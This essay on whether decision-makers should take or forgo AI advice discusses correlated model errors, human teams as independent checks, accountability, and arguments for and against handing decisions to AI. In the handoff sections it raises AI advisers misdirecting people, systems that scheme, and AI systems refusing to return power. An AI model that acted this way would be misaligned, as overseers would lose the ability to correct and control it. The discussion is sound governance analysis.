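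*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. This doesn't establish that the models are more alike than human forecasters are, because an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the others too. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

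A human team can be a better second check on an AI adviser than another AI system, even if the team is much less accurate, because its mistakes are more independent of the adviser's. In an invented example, the adviser misses 10% of dangerous models. A second AI system is equally accurate but misses 60% of the dangerous models that the first missed, so 6% get past both. A human team misses 30% of dangerous models, but its mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, so only 3% get past both the adviser and the team. Even if the team missed half of the models that the adviser missed, only 5% would get past both.

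But the team would miss 30% on its own. As long as nobody suspects misdirection, independence is a reason to have some people form a view before they see any AI advice, including AI-written briefs, but not to forgo the advice altogether. The example ignores false alarms, which become more frequent with each added check.

People in a group can also all make the same mistake. Robert Kennedy recalled that the president's advisers were almost unanimous before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, or at least that nobody senior spoke against it. He once agreed on a recommendation with a Cabinet officer, who learned minutes later that the president preferred the opposite and argued vigorously for that instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that government officials still choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. An executive whose safety team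 depends on her for promotion has a similar problem. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy suggested appointing a devil's advocate. An AI system could play that part for her because it has no career to risk, provided it hasn't been trained to flatter her.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* mentions that human judgement is harder for rivals to predict. A rival who steals a model's weights can run the model to predict what it will recommend, but nobody can copy a chief executive this way. A rival could also get a rougher prediction by paying for access to the same model. The difference matters mainly in negotiations and security, where being predictable is a disadvantage.

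### Answering for a decision

When Kokotajlo posted *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a reader asked where accountability fitted in, since the draft dealt only with trust and decisions. Accountability means that somebody can explain a decision and somebody will bear the consequences if it was bad.

The executive will bear the consequences whether or not she takes AI advice. Her board can dismiss her either way, just as it could if she had followed bad legal advice. She might even have to answer for refusing AI advice that would have warned her of the harm that followed.

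However, taking advice can make her less able to explain herself. If she followed a recommendation she couldn't check, she can tell the board what the system wrote but not whether it was sound. This is a good reason not to follow advice she doesn't understand, but no reason to avoid advice she does.

Unaided people don't always explain their decisions well either. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had suggested answering Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of 26 October and ignoring the tougher one that followed. White found that several colleagues had proposed this at the 27 October meeting before Kennedy spoke. We know this only because the president taped the discussion. An executive who wants to be accountable should therefore keep a record of who argued what, and an exchange with an AI system is easier to record than a conversation in a corridor.

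### Staying in practice and taking decisions back

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines that people have let AI systems run a company, a government or civilisation as a whole. The AI systems might later hand decisions back, for any of several reasons:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake, for example because too few people had agreed to it.
- They finish a limited task, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence.
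- They can't go further without becoming more capable, and can't make themselves trustworthy at that level.
- They discover that their own values are flawed and are honest enough to step aside.

The post concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that this isn't enough, because an institution can formally survive after its members have forgotten how to do its work. People who review AI proposals practise judging somebody else's solution, but not finding the options, deciding under pressure or carrying the decision through. They also hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that formed their judgement. Their reviews can sound competent for a long time, and if the AI performs well, nothing exposes the decline in their skills.

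This argument applies less strongly to AI advice than to handoff, because someone who weighs advice still makes the choice. It is plausible, but the reader contains no measurements, and the skill is useful only if people will need it again. They may well need it long before any civilisational handback. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended work with tools on its most capable models, so anyone there who had relied on it for analysis presumably had to manage with less. A company is most likely to switch off its AI system in a crisis, which is a bad time to discover that nobody can decide without it. According to the post, even AI systems that kept most decisions would consult people on subjects the systems hadn't mastered, such as philosophy.

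The executive can stay in practice without giving up AI advice entirely. If she makes one of her eight yearly strategic decisions unaided, she spends an extra seven days on it by the earlier figures, and she can choose one that won't delay anything else.

The argument about taking decisions back is weaker, because in each of the post's cases the AI systems return power willingly. If they refused, a competent parliament could do little unless it also controlled the data centres, and forgoing advice does not help it secure that control.

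### The case for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the essay on handoff as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks people should eventually stop making most high-stakes decisions. Developers can in principle build AI systems that are faster, more intelligent and more virtuous than people. Bentham's Bulldog favours systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response, because every past society made terrible moral errors and ours probably is too.

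The essay sets demanding conditions for letting AI systems take over most decisions. People would need strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. The systems would have to be far more intelligent than people, very good at philosophy, and stable in their preferences while remaining willing to change their minds for good reasons. They would also have to succeed first at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

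Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AI as their adviser, saying that letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. People also adopt the advice they resist least, so the errors that remain after they consult an AI are the ones they are most reluctant to correct. This second point is a serious objection to relying on advice, but it applies even more strongly to people who forgo advice.

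The chess comparison is less convincing. Carlsen's results prove that he is better than an amateur, but no AI system has a comparable record on questions such as whether a model deceives its testers. A veto can also be worth having even if the person is usually wrong when they use it. Suppose that an AI system picks the better of two options 95% of the time, a person does so 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, the person would wrongly overrule the system 285 times and rightly overrule it 35 times. The veto is worth having only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a good one. Such a veto would be foolish in chess, but it may be sensible for decisions about publishing a model's weights, where a mistaken veto mostly causes delay.

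Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that people could keep control of our solar system while AI systems decided what happens beyond it. The essay recognises the difficulty that voters can remove their representatives, and suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process for people to take power back. People would need practised institutions to use that process.

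Another safeguard in the essay is to hand over power only if models from several leading companies agree on a plan. If capable models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Passing a test for scheming also doesn't settle whose goals a system would pursue. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo compares handing power to AIs with a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal might still take more risks than the board would like.

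The essay is much more about whether to hand off than about when. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models lack sufficiently stable preferences, and wants a period in which people consult AI when making high-stakes decisions. The essay therefore supports taking AI advice for the executive today. It also points to a drawback of refusing, which is that if every leader permanently forwent AI advice, nobody would find out how good it had become. The executive could partly avoid this by having an AI system write down its recommendation and not reading it until she has decided.

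### Four kinds of decision

What decision-makers lose and gain by refusing AI advice depends on the decision. Refusing it protects them less when they have long enough to decide that they can check it. If they can reverse the decision, they can correct a mistake whether it was theirs or the AI's.

| Kind of decision | AI example | What forgoing advice costs | What forgoing advice protects |
|---|---|---|---|
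| Short window, reversible | Halting a test after a severe alarm | Very little: staff may halt a harmless test and lose some hours | A response that the suspect system can't influence, and staff who stay in practice |
| Short window, irreversible | Publishing a model's weights by a deadline five days away | Warnings that staff can't find in five days | A judgement free of misdirection that nobody could detect in time or undo later |
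| Long window, reversible | Dividing next year's computing power between research teams | Options and analysis that staff would have had time to check | Practice at deciding, at low risk |
| Long window, irreversible | Giving AI systems lasting legal authority over a public agency | New ideas, and possible agreements about how to limit that authority | An independent view of systems that stand to gain power, and people able to explain and answer for the choice |
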